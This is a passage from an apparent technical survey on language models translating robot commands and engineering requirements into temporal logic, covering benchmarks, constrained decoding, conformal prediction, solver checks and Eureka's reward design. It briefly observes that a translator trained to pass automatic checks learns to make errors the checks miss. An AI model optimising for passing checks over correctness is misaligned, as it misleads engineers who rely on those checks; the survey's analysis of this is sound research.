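### Two visits or one long stay

Let g mean that the robot is in the store, b that it is at the bank, and s that it is on First Street. The phrase "at least twice" is the easiest part to get wrong. A plausible attempt is

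```
F (g ∧ X F g)
```

At some step the robot is in the store, and at the next step or later it is in the store again. But a robot that walks in and stands still satisfies this, because g is true at two steps in a row. The formula counts time steps, and the user was counting visits. A correct version has to mention time spent outside the store:

```
F (g ∧ F (¬g ∧ F g))
```

This formula requires three steps $i < j < k$, with $g$ true at $i$, false at $j$ and true again at $k$, so the robot has to leave and come back. Lang2LTL's template for two separate visits is longer but logically equivalent.

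The clause `¬g U b` requires a trip to the bank before the robot enters the store. One trip to the bank covers both store visits, since the clause has no further effect once b has been true. The clause `G ¬s` forbids First Street throughout, even after the errand is finished. If the only way to the store leads along First Street, or if the robot is standing there when it receives the command, no plan exists. The whole command becomes

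```
F (g ∧ F (¬g ∧ F g)) ∧ (¬g U b) ∧ G ¬s
```

The table checks four routes against the clauses, assuming that the robot stays where it is after the last stop.

| Route | `F (g ∧ X F g)` | `F (g ∧ F (¬g ∧ F g))` | `¬g U b` | `G ¬s` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, Main Street, store, store | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bank, Main Street, store, Main Street, store | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Store, Main Street, bank, Main Street, store | yes | yes | no | yes |
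| Bank, First Street, store, Main Street, store | yes | yes | yes | no |

Only the second route does what the user asked. With the faulty clause, a planner that minimises steps would make the robot wait in the store, because going out and coming back takes longer. The mistranslation would not raise an error.

Even the correct formula depends on how the system decides whether g is true. In Lang2LTL's database, each place has a function that computes this from the robot's state. If the position estimate fluctuates while the robot stands in the doorway, g could turn false and then true again, which the formula would count as a second visit.

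### Tests in 21 cities and on a robot

For their main test, Liu and colleagues took landmarks in 21 cities from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and had GPT-4 describe them in other words. They inserted these descriptions into 100 commands per city. Lang2LTL found the phrases with 98.0% accuracy and linked them to landmarks with 98.2% accuracy. The complete system translated 81.8% of the commands correctly. If the stages failed independently, T5 would have translated about 85% of the sentence patterns correctly (0.818 / (0.980 × 0.982)), so most of the errors came from that stage.

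The system did worse on commands that other researchers had collected from people. It translated 49.4% of the commands in a set about outdoor landmarks and 78.3% of the commands from CleanUp World, some of which use formula structures that were missing from its training data.

Liu and colleagues also tested the sentence-pattern step separately. The fine-tuned models did best on new wordings of familiar formulas. Accuracy fell on new formulas, and fell further when a whole type of formula was missing from the training data. In that case only GPT-3 and GPT-4, prompted with examples, still got a meaningful share right, mostly short formulas or ones that shared parts with familiar types. The fine-tuned models' most common error was producing a formula that matched none of the known types but was still valid, so a parser would accept it.

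In the robot test, Lang2LTL received 58 commands in two indoor environments. The robot carried out 40 of them correctly and rightly refused 12. Six of the refused commands contradicted themselves, such as an order to go to the counter but never visit it, and the layout appears to have made the other six impossible. Lang2LTL mistranslated the remaining six commands. It translated "at least five times" correctly in both environments but failed on "at least six times", probably because its training patterns stopped at five.

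The paper compares these results with those of Code as Policies, in which a language model writes Python code that controls the robot directly. Code as Policies produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 commands that Lang2LTL had handled correctly, a selection that favours Lang2LTL. It also succeeded on two of the six commands that Lang2LTL got wrong, including the one about six visits.

### Four separate scores

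Lang2LTL's high grounding score is partly due to how GPT-4 reworded the landmarks. One example in its prompt changes the restaurant name Fortuna Cafe to "Chinese cafe on South King Street", which still shares the street and cuisine with the database entry. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) made grounding harder in its benchmark, VLTL-Bench, which covers search and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse. In the warehouse, "long chair" stands for `bench` and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for `wine_glass`.

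The benchmark scores four abilities separately:

- Phrase extraction measures how far the phrases that the model marks overlap with the correct ones.
- Translation gives the model a sentence with the correct phrases already replaced by symbols and checks the formula.
- Grounding checks whether the model links each phrase to the right action and object.
- Trace checking tests the finished formula on two traces, which are records of what is true at each step. The formula should accept one trace and reject the other.

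The table gives the best result for each stage, and different models achieved them.

| Stage | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase extraction | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation of the sentence pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding, per phrase | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding, all phrases in a command | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Trace checking, both traces right | 54.4% | 60.8% | 46.2% |

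NL2TL scored perfectly when it was evaluated only on the sentence pattern, though a perfect score is easier to reach because the benchmark has just 43 patterns. When it also had to find and ground the phrases, it got only about half of the commands right. The paper reports end-to-end accuracies of 54.4%, 60.1% and 46.2%.

Even these figures are probably too high. They are almost identical to the trace-checking scores, which suggests that they come from the same test rather than a comparison with the reference formula. In the warehouse, no model grounded all the phrases correctly in more than 13% of commands, so about a third of the formulas must have passed both traces despite a wrong symbol. For example, one command requires the robot, at every moment, to deliver a bench, wait, or look for a wine glass. If the translator writes `cup` instead of `wine_glass`, the formula still accepts a trace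 in which the robot waits throughout and rejects one in which it does none of these things. English and colleagues suggest using trace checking instead of comparing formulas with a reference, but two traces per command are too few for that.

These tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Rosa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini was much worse than GPT-5.5 at writing problem files, so current models would probably ground these phrases better too. Giving the models the full list of the scenario's actions and objects did not reliably help. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's per-phrase score from 23.8% to 34.4% in the warehouse but lowered it from 67.4% to 27.9% for traffic lights.

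### Allowing only valid formulas

A language model writes a formula one token at a time, where a token is a word, symbol or part of a word. At each step it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Grammar-constrained decoding removes all tokens that would break the grammar at that point. If $V_t$ is the set of tokens allowed at step $t$, the new probabilities are

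$$p'(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V_t} e^{z_u}} \quad \text{for } v \in V_t, \qquad p'(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a system called GraFT. Its T5 model has a vocabulary of 32,182 tokens, of which the grammar allows between one and 20 at any step. GraFT applies the same restriction during training, so the model only has to learn to choose between valid tokens. On three older benchmarks, GraFT improved end-to-end accuracy by an average of 5.5% over earlier methods, and by 14.1% on domains that were missing from its training data.

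GraFT also restricts how the model marks phrases. When GPT-4o replaced phrases in a sentence with symbols, it sometimes changed the rest of the sentence as well. In one case it dropped "eventually", which the translation needed. GraFT's model can only attach a number to each word, so it cannot alter the sentence. It can also give a pronoun such as "it" the same number as the noun it refers to, whereas Lang2LTL does not handle pronouns.

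The grammar guarantees a well-formed formula, but it does not depend on the command. For two allowed tokens $v$ and $w$, the ratio $p'(v)/p'(w)$ equals $e^{z_v - z_w}$, the same as before the restriction. If a trained model gives a wrong but grammatical operator a higher probability than the right one, it still does so under the restriction. Both versions of "at least twice" are grammatical, and so is a formula that swaps the bank and the store.

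### Asking a person when the model is uncertain

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a translation system that asks for help when it is uncertain. The system builds a formula one symbol at a time, asking GPT-4o for the next symbol ten times. It measures its confidence in a symbol by the share of answers that name it, and discards symbols below a threshold. If one symbol remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps only the symbols that both models support. If there is still more than one, a person chooses. The person can stop the translation if no correct symbol is left.

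The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to set error rates. Each calibration task $i$ has a correct formula with symbols $s_i(1), s_i(2), \dots$, and $F^m(s_i(k))$ is the share of model $m$'s answers that name the correct symbol at step $k$. The task's score depends on the worst step:

$$r_i = 1 - \min_{k,\,m} F^m(s_i(k))$$

If one model names the correct symbol in seven of ten answers at one step, and both models always name it at every other step, the score is 0.3. A high score means that a model rarely named the correct symbol at some step.

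Suppose there are 200 calibration tasks and the user wants 95% of translations to be correct. The system sorts the 200 scores and takes the 191st smallest as its cut-off $q$. It then keeps a symbol only if its share is at least $1 - q$. If a new task comes from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 positions among them. The chance that it is no higher than $q$ is therefore at least

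$$\frac{191}{201} \approx 95.02\%$$

When the score is at most $q$, the correct symbol has a share of at least $1 - q$ at every step with both models, so it is never eliminated. If it is the only symbol left, the system uses it. Otherwise, the person can pick it, and the finished formula is correct in both cases. For an error rate $\alpha$ and $D$ calibration tasks, the cut-off is the score ranked $\lceil (D+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from lowest to highest, and the share of correct translations is at least $1 - \alpha$.

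The 95% target is an average over tasks drawn from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't give the probability that any particular command is translated correctly. In the dataset that Sundarsingh and colleagues use, 19.5% of the tasks are hard, meaning that they involve more than four propositions. If the system translated every other task correctly, it could get about a quarter of the hard ones wrong and still reach 95% overall. A user who gives only long commands could see far more errors than the target suggests. The target also assumes that the person always recognises the correct symbol, which takes some knowledge of temporal logic.

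Whether a translation is correct also depends on how the people who wrote the calibration formulas read the command. One command tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" something. This could mean that the robot should make the delivery before it reaches the street or only afterwards. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted only the reading they had intended as correct. They note that the guarantee may fail for a user who understands such commands differently.

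Their experiments show that much depends on whether the commands come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The familiar tasks involved moving, picking things up, putting them down and taking pictures. For the unfamiliar tasks, they kept the same calibration data but gave the system commands about sending messages, talking to people and exploring.

| Target | Familiar tasks, correct | Familiar tasks, person asked | Unfamiliar tasks, correct | Unfamiliar tasks, person asked |
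|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the results are close to the targets and the system rarely needs a person's help. This is largely because of the second model, without which the system asked for help with 30% to 37% of the tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, 15% to 20% of translations failed, but the system asked for help with only a few more tasks than it did on familiar ones. A user who moves the robot to a new kind of work would therefore get almost no warning that the guarantee no longer applies.

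Many of the mistakes were misplaced brackets. For a command to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there, GPT-4o wrote `F (monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument`. The `G monument` at the end requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step. If it starts anywhere else, no plan exists, so this error would usually be visible. The correct formula is `F (monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument)`.

Sundarsingh and colleagues also tested translators that never ask for help. When their system always used GPT-4o's most frequent answer, it translated 87.4% of 182 tasks correctly. Lang2LTL reached 82.9% with worked examples from this setting added to its prompts, but only 53.5% without them. A language model that wrote plans directly, without a formula, succeeded on 88%. On these tasks, adding a formal language did not by itself make the robot more likely to do what the user wanted. The higher rates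 came from detecting uncertainty and asking for help.

### Choosing from fixed answers

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use classification instead of text generation. Their translator builds on Laya, a classifier with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each of several given answers. The translator has a catalogue of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and, if so, which one. Each answer selects part of a prepared template, and a program joins the parts with "and". The translator answers all the questions in a single pass, which takes about 0.06 seconds on an older laptop and about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that fits on a robot.

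When no catalogue can cover all the possible formulas, a second version builds the formula level by level. It chooses the outermost operator first, then fills the open positions below it, down to at most 16 levels. A mistake at one level carries over to the levels below.

Schön and colleagues tested the translators on three sets of commands and counted an answer as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference. The first set contains delivery commands from Sundarsingh and colleagues. The second contains only formulas whose operator structures do not appear in the training data, and it was the only set that required the second version. The third contains commands for a mine rover that a language model rephrased.

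| Translator | Delivery robot | New formula shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier by Schön and colleagues | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most accurate of the language models small enough to run on the robot. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which run in data centres, did better than all the local models but still got about a quarter of the new formula shapes wrong. All the translators received a list of possible symbols with each command, and a place such as "street 5" resembled its symbol, `street_5`. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current models would ground "glass for alcoholic beverage".

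A translator with fixed answers can only be right if the correct formula is among those it can produce. Its accuracy is the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{expressible}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{expressible})$$

For the delivery robot, the catalogue can express 674 of the 678 reference formulas (99.4%), so nearly all the errors came from wrong choices. But Schön and colleagues designed this catalogue after looking at the reference formulas. For the mine rover, they defined the permitted commands themselves, and the catalogue covers all of them, but real users would not keep to such a list.

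The general pattern library does not cover all of the command about the store. It has templates for avoiding a place and for avoiding it until some event, which cover First Street and the bank, but none for separate repeat visits. The closest option is a sequence of two places, store and store, which gives `F (store ∧ F store)`. A single visit satisfies this formula because "eventually" includes the present step. The second version could build the correct formula, but its accuracy on new formula shapes was only 66.3%.

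The translator cannot refuse such a command or ask about it, because Schön and colleagues designed it to work without clarification from the user. If it finds none of its patterns in a command, it returns the formula "true", which every behaviour satisfies.

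## Engineering requirements in temporal logic

Requirements for spacecraft or medical devices are harder to translate than most robot commands because they are longer, nest exceptions inside conditions, and often leave the timing unstated. Engineers translate them into LTL mainly for model checking, in which a program searches the possible runs of a design for one that violates the formula. If the formula is wrong, the model checker may report faults in a sound design or pass one that breaks the requirement. A controller-synthesis tool can also take the formula as its objective, in which case it builds the mistake into the controller.

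In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. One system turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun, and the other controls thrusters and fuel flow. The requirements average 44 tokens, nearly three times as long as sentences in common academic test sets. GPT-4o (2024) translated 49 of them correctly without examples. It found 98.5% of the basic conditions, such as sensor states and thresholds, so most of its mistakes came from combining them.

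### An output that may take time

One requirement concerns a navigation system in its "inertial navigation valid mode". In this mode the output "will be set" to one of four types of computation. Let v mean that the mode is valid and o that the output has one of the four settings. The arrow → means "if … then", and an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. GPT-4o's formula amounts to

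```
G (v → o)
```

and the reference to

```
G (v → F o)
```

Suppose the mode becomes valid at step 2 and the computer needs two more steps to choose a setting.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| o | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| `v → o` | true | false | false | true | true |
| `v → F o` | true | true | true | true | true |

GPT-4o's formula requires the output immediately, so a model checker would report a fault in a design that works as intended. The reference formula allows the delay, but it also allows an output at step 4,000, because the operator F ("eventually") sets no deadline. Ma and colleagues left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as "within 5 seconds", because LTL cannot express them.

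Their other example depends on how "unless" is translated. The requirement is that while the system computes angles from two inertial modules (d), the input angle must be a weighted average of both (w), unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns (e). GPT-4o wrote the equivalent of `G ((d ∧ ¬e) → w)`. Ma and colleagues count this as wrong because their reference formula is `G (d → (w U e))`.

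The reference is itself open to dispute, even though two specialists independently formalised each requirement in the test set and a senior engineer reviewed the results. "Until" requires e to happen eventually, so a system that stays on two modules forever and always uses the right average would violate the reference, although it satisfies the original sentence. GPT-4o's formula accepts that run. The two formulas also differ if the system stops using both modules before e occurs, since only the reference then requires the average to continue.

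### Splitting the sentence before translating it

In the method that Ma and colleagues propose, Req2LTL, the language model doesn't write LTL. It breaks the requirement into a tree, and a program turns the tree into a formula:

1. The model looks for a time expression or an operating mode that governs the whole sentence. A mode becomes the condition of an "always, if … then" statement. If the sentence has neither, the model assumes "always".
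2. It splits the rest at words for timing and logic, such as "until" and "or", and repeats this until each piece holds one basic condition.
3. It rewrites each basic condition in a fixed pattern, such as a variable, a comparison sign and a value.
4. A program checks the tree, for example that "until" has exactly two branches.
5. The program converts the tree into LTL by fixed rules.

For the navigation requirement, the tree should have "always" at the top, then the valid mode as a condition, then four options joined by "or", each under its own "eventually". The model sets the timing of each piece separately instead of writing the whole formula at once. The conversion in step 5 adds no errors, but if the model leaves "eventually" out of the tree, the formula will lack it too.

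The table shows the results with GPT-4o on the 112 requirements.

| Method | Correct | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, no examples | 43.8% | 89.3% |
| NL2TL, an earlier prompting method | 65.2% | 94.6% |
| Req2LTL | 88.4% | 100% |
| Req2LTL without the tree | 65.2% | 98.2% |
| Req2LTL with the tree built in one step | 58.9% | 94.6% |
| Req2LTL without the check of the tree | 84.8% | 90.2% |

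The tree alone did not produce the gain. GPT-4o did worse when it had to build the tree in one step than when it used no tree. Checking the tree mostly improved the syntax and raised the share of correct formulas by less than four percentage points.

Thirteen formulas were still wrong, which Ma and colleagues attribute to ambiguity or missing context. One requirement is that a control system start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. The model wrote "eventually", while the reference has "next step". Neither quite matches the phrase, and LTL has no operator that does. Engineers given a diagram of the tree corrected all 13 within ten minutes, though this does not show whether they would have spotted the errors without references.

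The requirements are confidential, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. But outsiders cannot run newer models on them either.

### Newer models on public requirements

The closest update is Newcomb and Ochoa's *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026). They tested six models from 2025 on 15 requirements chosen from seven public software documents. Each model received two worked examples and translated every requirement five times in separate sessions. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand.

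| Model | Correct, single attempt | At least one of five correct | Pairs of attempts with the same formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 87% | 43% |

Syntax was hardly a problem, with only two errors recorded. Two of the 15 requirements produced about 40% of all the wrong formulas. One of these allows an operator to override an automatic setting manually, except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. Let a mean that the automatic setting is active, e and h that the two conditions hold, and p that the system permits an override. GPT-5 mini wrote

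```
G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)
```

This formula requires the system to permit an override when neither condition holds. During EMCON, e is true, so the left side of the implication is false and the whole implication is true whatever the system does. A system that always permits overrides therefore satisfies the formula, although the requirement forbids them during EMCON. To enforce the exception, the implication has to run the other way, from permission to the absence of both conditions:

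```
G (p → (¬e ∧ ¬h))
```

Newcomb and Ochoa found the reversed implication across models. Only five of the 30 attempts at this requirement were correct, and four of the six models failed every time.

The other difficult requirement lets only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else can only listen. Only eight of 30 attempts were correct, because many formulas covered only the speaker or only the listeners. Another requirement tells a system to retry a failed setup until one of several things happens. The researchers had rated it as hard, but all 30 attempts were correct. Although it has many parts, its wording closely follows the "if" and "until" of the logic.

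Single-attempt scores of 63% to 83% suggest that models have improved since GPT-4o's 44%, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the requirements and judges were different and GPT-4o had no examples to follow. With 15 requirements, each is worth almost seven percentage points, and leaving out the two hardest would raise the average across models from about 75% to 83%. Even newer models do not seem to have solved the problem, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 often failed on unfamiliar formula structures in the tests by Schön and colleagues.

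### Why published accuracies differ so much

Other studies from 2026 report much lower figures. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. On their test set, 93.7% of its formulas had correct syntax, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. Older general models did worse. GPT-4o reached 14.7% with five examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 15.4%.

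In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 72 queries for UPPAAL, a verification tool that can estimate from simulated runs how likely a system is to reach a given state. The queries are not written in LTL, but they raise the same scoring problem. Exactly 34.7% matched the reference text word for word, and the share accepted rose to 77.8% after a language model judged the rest.

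Some of the spread comes from the difficulty of the requirements. With the NL2TL method, GPT-4o scored about 96% on three academic test sets and 65% on the aerospace requirements. The academic sentences are short and contain placeholders instead of technical conditions. The real gap may be wider, because the academic scores counted only exact text matches, while experts accepted equivalent formulas for the aerospace requirements. Formulas in Quansah and Bonnah's test set nest five levels deep on average and 22 at most.

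The scoring rule can matter as much as the requirements. Unlike an exact text match, a test of logical equivalence accepts `b ∧ a` if the reference has `a ∧ b`. For formulas φ and ψ, a solver looks for a run that satisfies one and violates the other:

$$\varphi \wedge \neg\psi \quad\text{or}\quad \neg\varphi \wedge \psi$$

If no run satisfies one formula and violates the other, the formulas are equivalent. For the navigation requirement, every run that satisfies `G (v → o)` also satisfies `G (v → F o)`, but the run with the delayed output satisfies only `G (v → F o)`. The solver shows that GPT-4o's formula, `G (v → o)`, is too strict and returns an example run that satisfies only the other formula.

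Equivalence tests still depend on symbol names. A formula about `light_on` is not equivalent to one about `warning_light` unless someone matches the two symbols. Quansah and Bonnah gave the models a list of defined symbols, and the models most often failed by using symbols that didn't match the list or by inventing new ones. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models choose their own names and judged whether the result made sense. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between their scores.

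A language model acting as judge can recognise equivalent queries that use different names, but its errors affect the score. In the test by Tagliaferro and colleagues, the judge accepted all 25 of the factory queries that did not match the reference exactly, but only three of 12 such queries for a robot that carries things for a user. The researchers also instructed the judge to tolerate small differences in time limits, although "within 60 seconds" and "within 70 seconds" are different requirements. They report no human check of its decisions. At least a third of the queries were right, since they matched the reference exactly, but the reliability of the 77.8% figure depends on the judge.

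The effect of model age is hardest to isolate because none of these studies ran both GPT-4o and a 2026 model on the same requirements.

Scores for translating individual sentences also don't count requirements that never reach the translator. Tagliaferro and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract the requirements from longer system descriptions, and it missed 28 of the 71 that people had listed. It also invented some, such as a safe following distance. In a separate step, it had to discard requirements that the model of the system could not express, but it kept five of the 19. Balyo and colleagues found the same kind of error in planning goals.

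### Checks that need no reference

A solver can test a few properties of a formula φ without information about its intended meaning. Let $L(\varphi)$ be the set of all runs that satisfy φ. The formula is satisfiable if $L(\varphi)$ contains at least one run, and non-trivial if $L(\varphi)$ also excludes at least one run.

Contradictions are easy to recognise in a short formula such as `G ¬r ∧ F r`, which rules out requests and also demands one. Trivial formulas can look more plausible. Suppose the requirement is that every request is followed by another request, and a model writes

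```
G (r → F r)
```

Since "eventually" includes the present step, each request satisfies the condition by itself, so no run can violate the formula. The correct version is `G (r → X F r)`, which requires another request at a later step.

Vacuity is a subtler fault. A formula holds vacuously if it is true only because its trigger never occurs. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, use a small example that shows how this can happen. One requirement states that every request must be granted, and another that requests will not be granted. With g for "granted", they become

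```
G (r → F g) ∧ G ¬g
```

This formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, but it holds only if nobody ever makes a request. To detect the problem, we can add `F r`, "some request occurs", and run a solver, which will find that the extended formula has no solution. The same test works for any trigger in a set of requirements. A similar problem arises in model checking, where a navigation system that never enters its valid mode satisfies `G (v → F o)` whatever it does with its output.

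Such checks can also reveal mistranslations. Andresel and colleagues included the requirement that some request will be made, so their solver reported a conflict. When they reworded the prohibition as "no request shall be granted", the model wrote `G ¬r`, which forbids requests instead of grants. The solver again reported a conflict, as it would have with the correct translation, so engineers still have to check the conflicting formulas to see whether the requirements or the translation caused the problem.

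GPT-5 mini's formula for the manual override passes all three checks. A system that always permits overrides satisfies it, a system that never permits them can violate it, and its trigger can occur. But the formula allows what the requirement forbids. Quansah and Bonnah give a more abstract example, in which the translator writes `(p U q) → r` instead of `p U (q → r)`. A run in which p holds at step 1, q holds only from step 2, and r never holds violates the first formula and satisfies the second. Misplaced operators like this made up 41% of the errors in a sample of 100 wrong formulas that had passed the checks.

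According to the same study's error breakdown, 71.6% of the wrong formulas passed the checks for syntax, satisfiability and non-triviality. The overall pass rate implies a higher share, roughly 80%. About 86% of all outputs passed and 28% were correct, so about 58% passed but were wrong, out of the 72% that were wrong.

Quansah and Bonnah also used the checks in training, through reinforcement learning that rewarded the translator for formulas that passed. This raised the share of correct formulas from 18.2% to 27.8%, although the reward never compared a formula with its requirement. But passing the checks became weaker evidence that a formula was correct, because a translator that has learned to avoid detectable mistakes will mostly make ones that the checks miss. The pass rates imply that the checks would have stopped about a third of the wrong formulas without this training and only a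 fifth with it.

### Sentences with more than one reading

A single reference translation can also hide other reasonable translations of a requirement. For *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate, and at least nine of the 36 were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant that b holds now or at the next step, while the model's translation required b two steps later. Many readers would probably take it to mean that b holds at both of the next two steps.

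Suppose a holds only at step 1.

| Formula | b only at step 2 | b only at step 3 | b at steps 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G (a → (b ∨ X b))`, the expert's meaning | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| `G (a → X X b)`, the model's translation | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| `G (a → (X b ∧ X X b))`, b at both steps | violated | violated | satisfied |

nl2spec makes such choices visible by showing the user which phrase produced which part of the formula. Here the user can see that "b must hold in the next two steps" became `X X b`, change that part to `b ∨ X b`, and have the model translate the sentence again. The display also helps the user correct mistakes. The model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as `G (a ∧ b)`, which requires both to be true all the time. The user can fix this by replacing the part for "b holds as well" with `→ b`.

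With Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, nl2spec translated 16 of the 36 sentences correctly at first and 31 after up to three rounds of edits. Cosler and colleagues knew the intended formulas, so the improvement shows that users can correct a misreading once they recognise it.

Some ambiguities don't affect the result. The sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds" can be bracketed as `(a U b) ∨ G a` or `a U (b ∨ G a)`. The two formulas are equivalent, because both require a to hold forever or until b does. Cosler and colleagues present the sentence as a case for human supervision, but an equivalence test would save the user from having to choose between the formulas.

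Andresel and colleagues translated the same 36 sentences with Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open-weight model. It got 50.0% correct when only the expert's meaning counted and 63.9%, or five more sentences, when any plausible reading counted. The stricter score penalizes the model for not guessing which reading the expert meant. The more lenient score is less useful to an engineer, who still gets the wrong formula if the model picks a reading she didn't intend without flagging the ambiguity.

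Examples in the prompt can determine how a model interprets an ambiguous requirement. "Whenever a and b do not hold" might mean that both are false or that at least one is. Andresel and colleagues had their system retrieve similar sentences and their translations from a small database. The model adopted the interpretation used in a near copy of this sentence when the database contained one, and chose the other interpretation when it didn't. A company could use such examples to enforce its own conventions, but examples that overlap with the test sentences also inflate test scores. The strict score was 75.0% with overlapping examples and 50.0% without them.

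### Comparing repeated translations

Comparing several independent translations of one sentence can reveal an ambiguity without a reference translation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that uses a solver to test whether such translations are equivalent. It treats lasting disagreement as a sign of ambiguity and uses a concrete case where the translations differ to clarify the requirement. For "in the next two steps", the software could ask whether the requirement is met if b holds only at step 2.

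A system that compares repeated attempts at a translation has to compare what the formulas mean. Newcomb and Ochoa measured how often two attempts by the same model produced the same formula, ignoring symbol names and unimportant brackets. If three of five attempts take one form and two take another, four of the ten possible pairs agree, which gives 40%. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy but the lowest agreement, at 37%, partly because it wrote the same condition in different ways. A system that compared text would send many of GPT-5.2's correct answers back for review.

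As with Sonnet 4.6's repeated problem files, several attempts can agree on a wrong answer. Changing the input may expose some errors that repetition does not. Andresel and colleagues took six sentences with the same structure, such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every order is eventually shipped". Without their additional tools, Qwen2.5-14B translated three of them correctly and gave the other three the form `G F q`. For orders, that formula requires shipments to continue forever, even if nobody places an order. Comparing the six formulas would have exposed the problem without a reference translation.

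Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's rules. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into a set of logical rules called a policy. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the text into logic, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. According to DevPath's third-party guide *automated reasoning checks*, the models work independently and their agreement determines a confidence score. A solver then compares the translated answer with the policy.

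In *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but gives no test set or scoring rule for this claim. The figure applies to verdicts on a chatbot's answers, not to the share of handbook rules that the service translates correctly. A repost of AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure to unambiguous translations. If the translations were unambiguous for 700 of 1,000 answers, 99% accuracy would mean seven wrong verdicts among those 700, and the figure would not cover the other 300.

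A mistake in the policy can also affect every verdict. Suppose a handbook states that only staff who have worked there for a year may take parental leave, but the service reverses the implication, so the policy grants leave to everyone who has worked there for a year and excludes no one else. If the chatbot then promises leave to someone who joined three months ago, the solver will find no contradiction, even if all the models translate the answer correctly. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) notes that the quality of the results depends on how well the policy is defined. AWS has customers test their policies with sample questions and answers, which would reveal this error if one of the samples concerned a recent hire.

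## Eureka: reward code written and revised by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates reward code by the behaviour it trains. A solver can test whether two temporal-logic formulas mean the same thing, but a similar comparison is less useful for reward code, because two functions that return very different numbers can train the same behaviour. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote the reward functions and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained a simulated robot with each one. A human-written program then scored how well the robot did the task, and much of Eureka's success depends on that program.

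### The reward design problem

The formal definition comes from a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. A reward design problem has four parts:

- $M$ is the model of the world, with its states, its actions and the rules for how actions change states.
- $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions to choose from.
- $\mathcal A_M$ is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy trained in $M$.
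- $F$ is the fitness function, which gives any policy a single number.

The designer looks for the reward function whose trained policy has the highest fitness:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal R} F(\mathcal A_M(R))$$

In Eureka, the designer is GPT-4, which writes $R$ as Python code. GPT-4 also receives a description of the task, such as "To open the cabinet door", which helps it guess a good function. The description does not appear in the formula, so a function that ignores it is still a perfect solution if the policy trained with that function gets the highest fitness.

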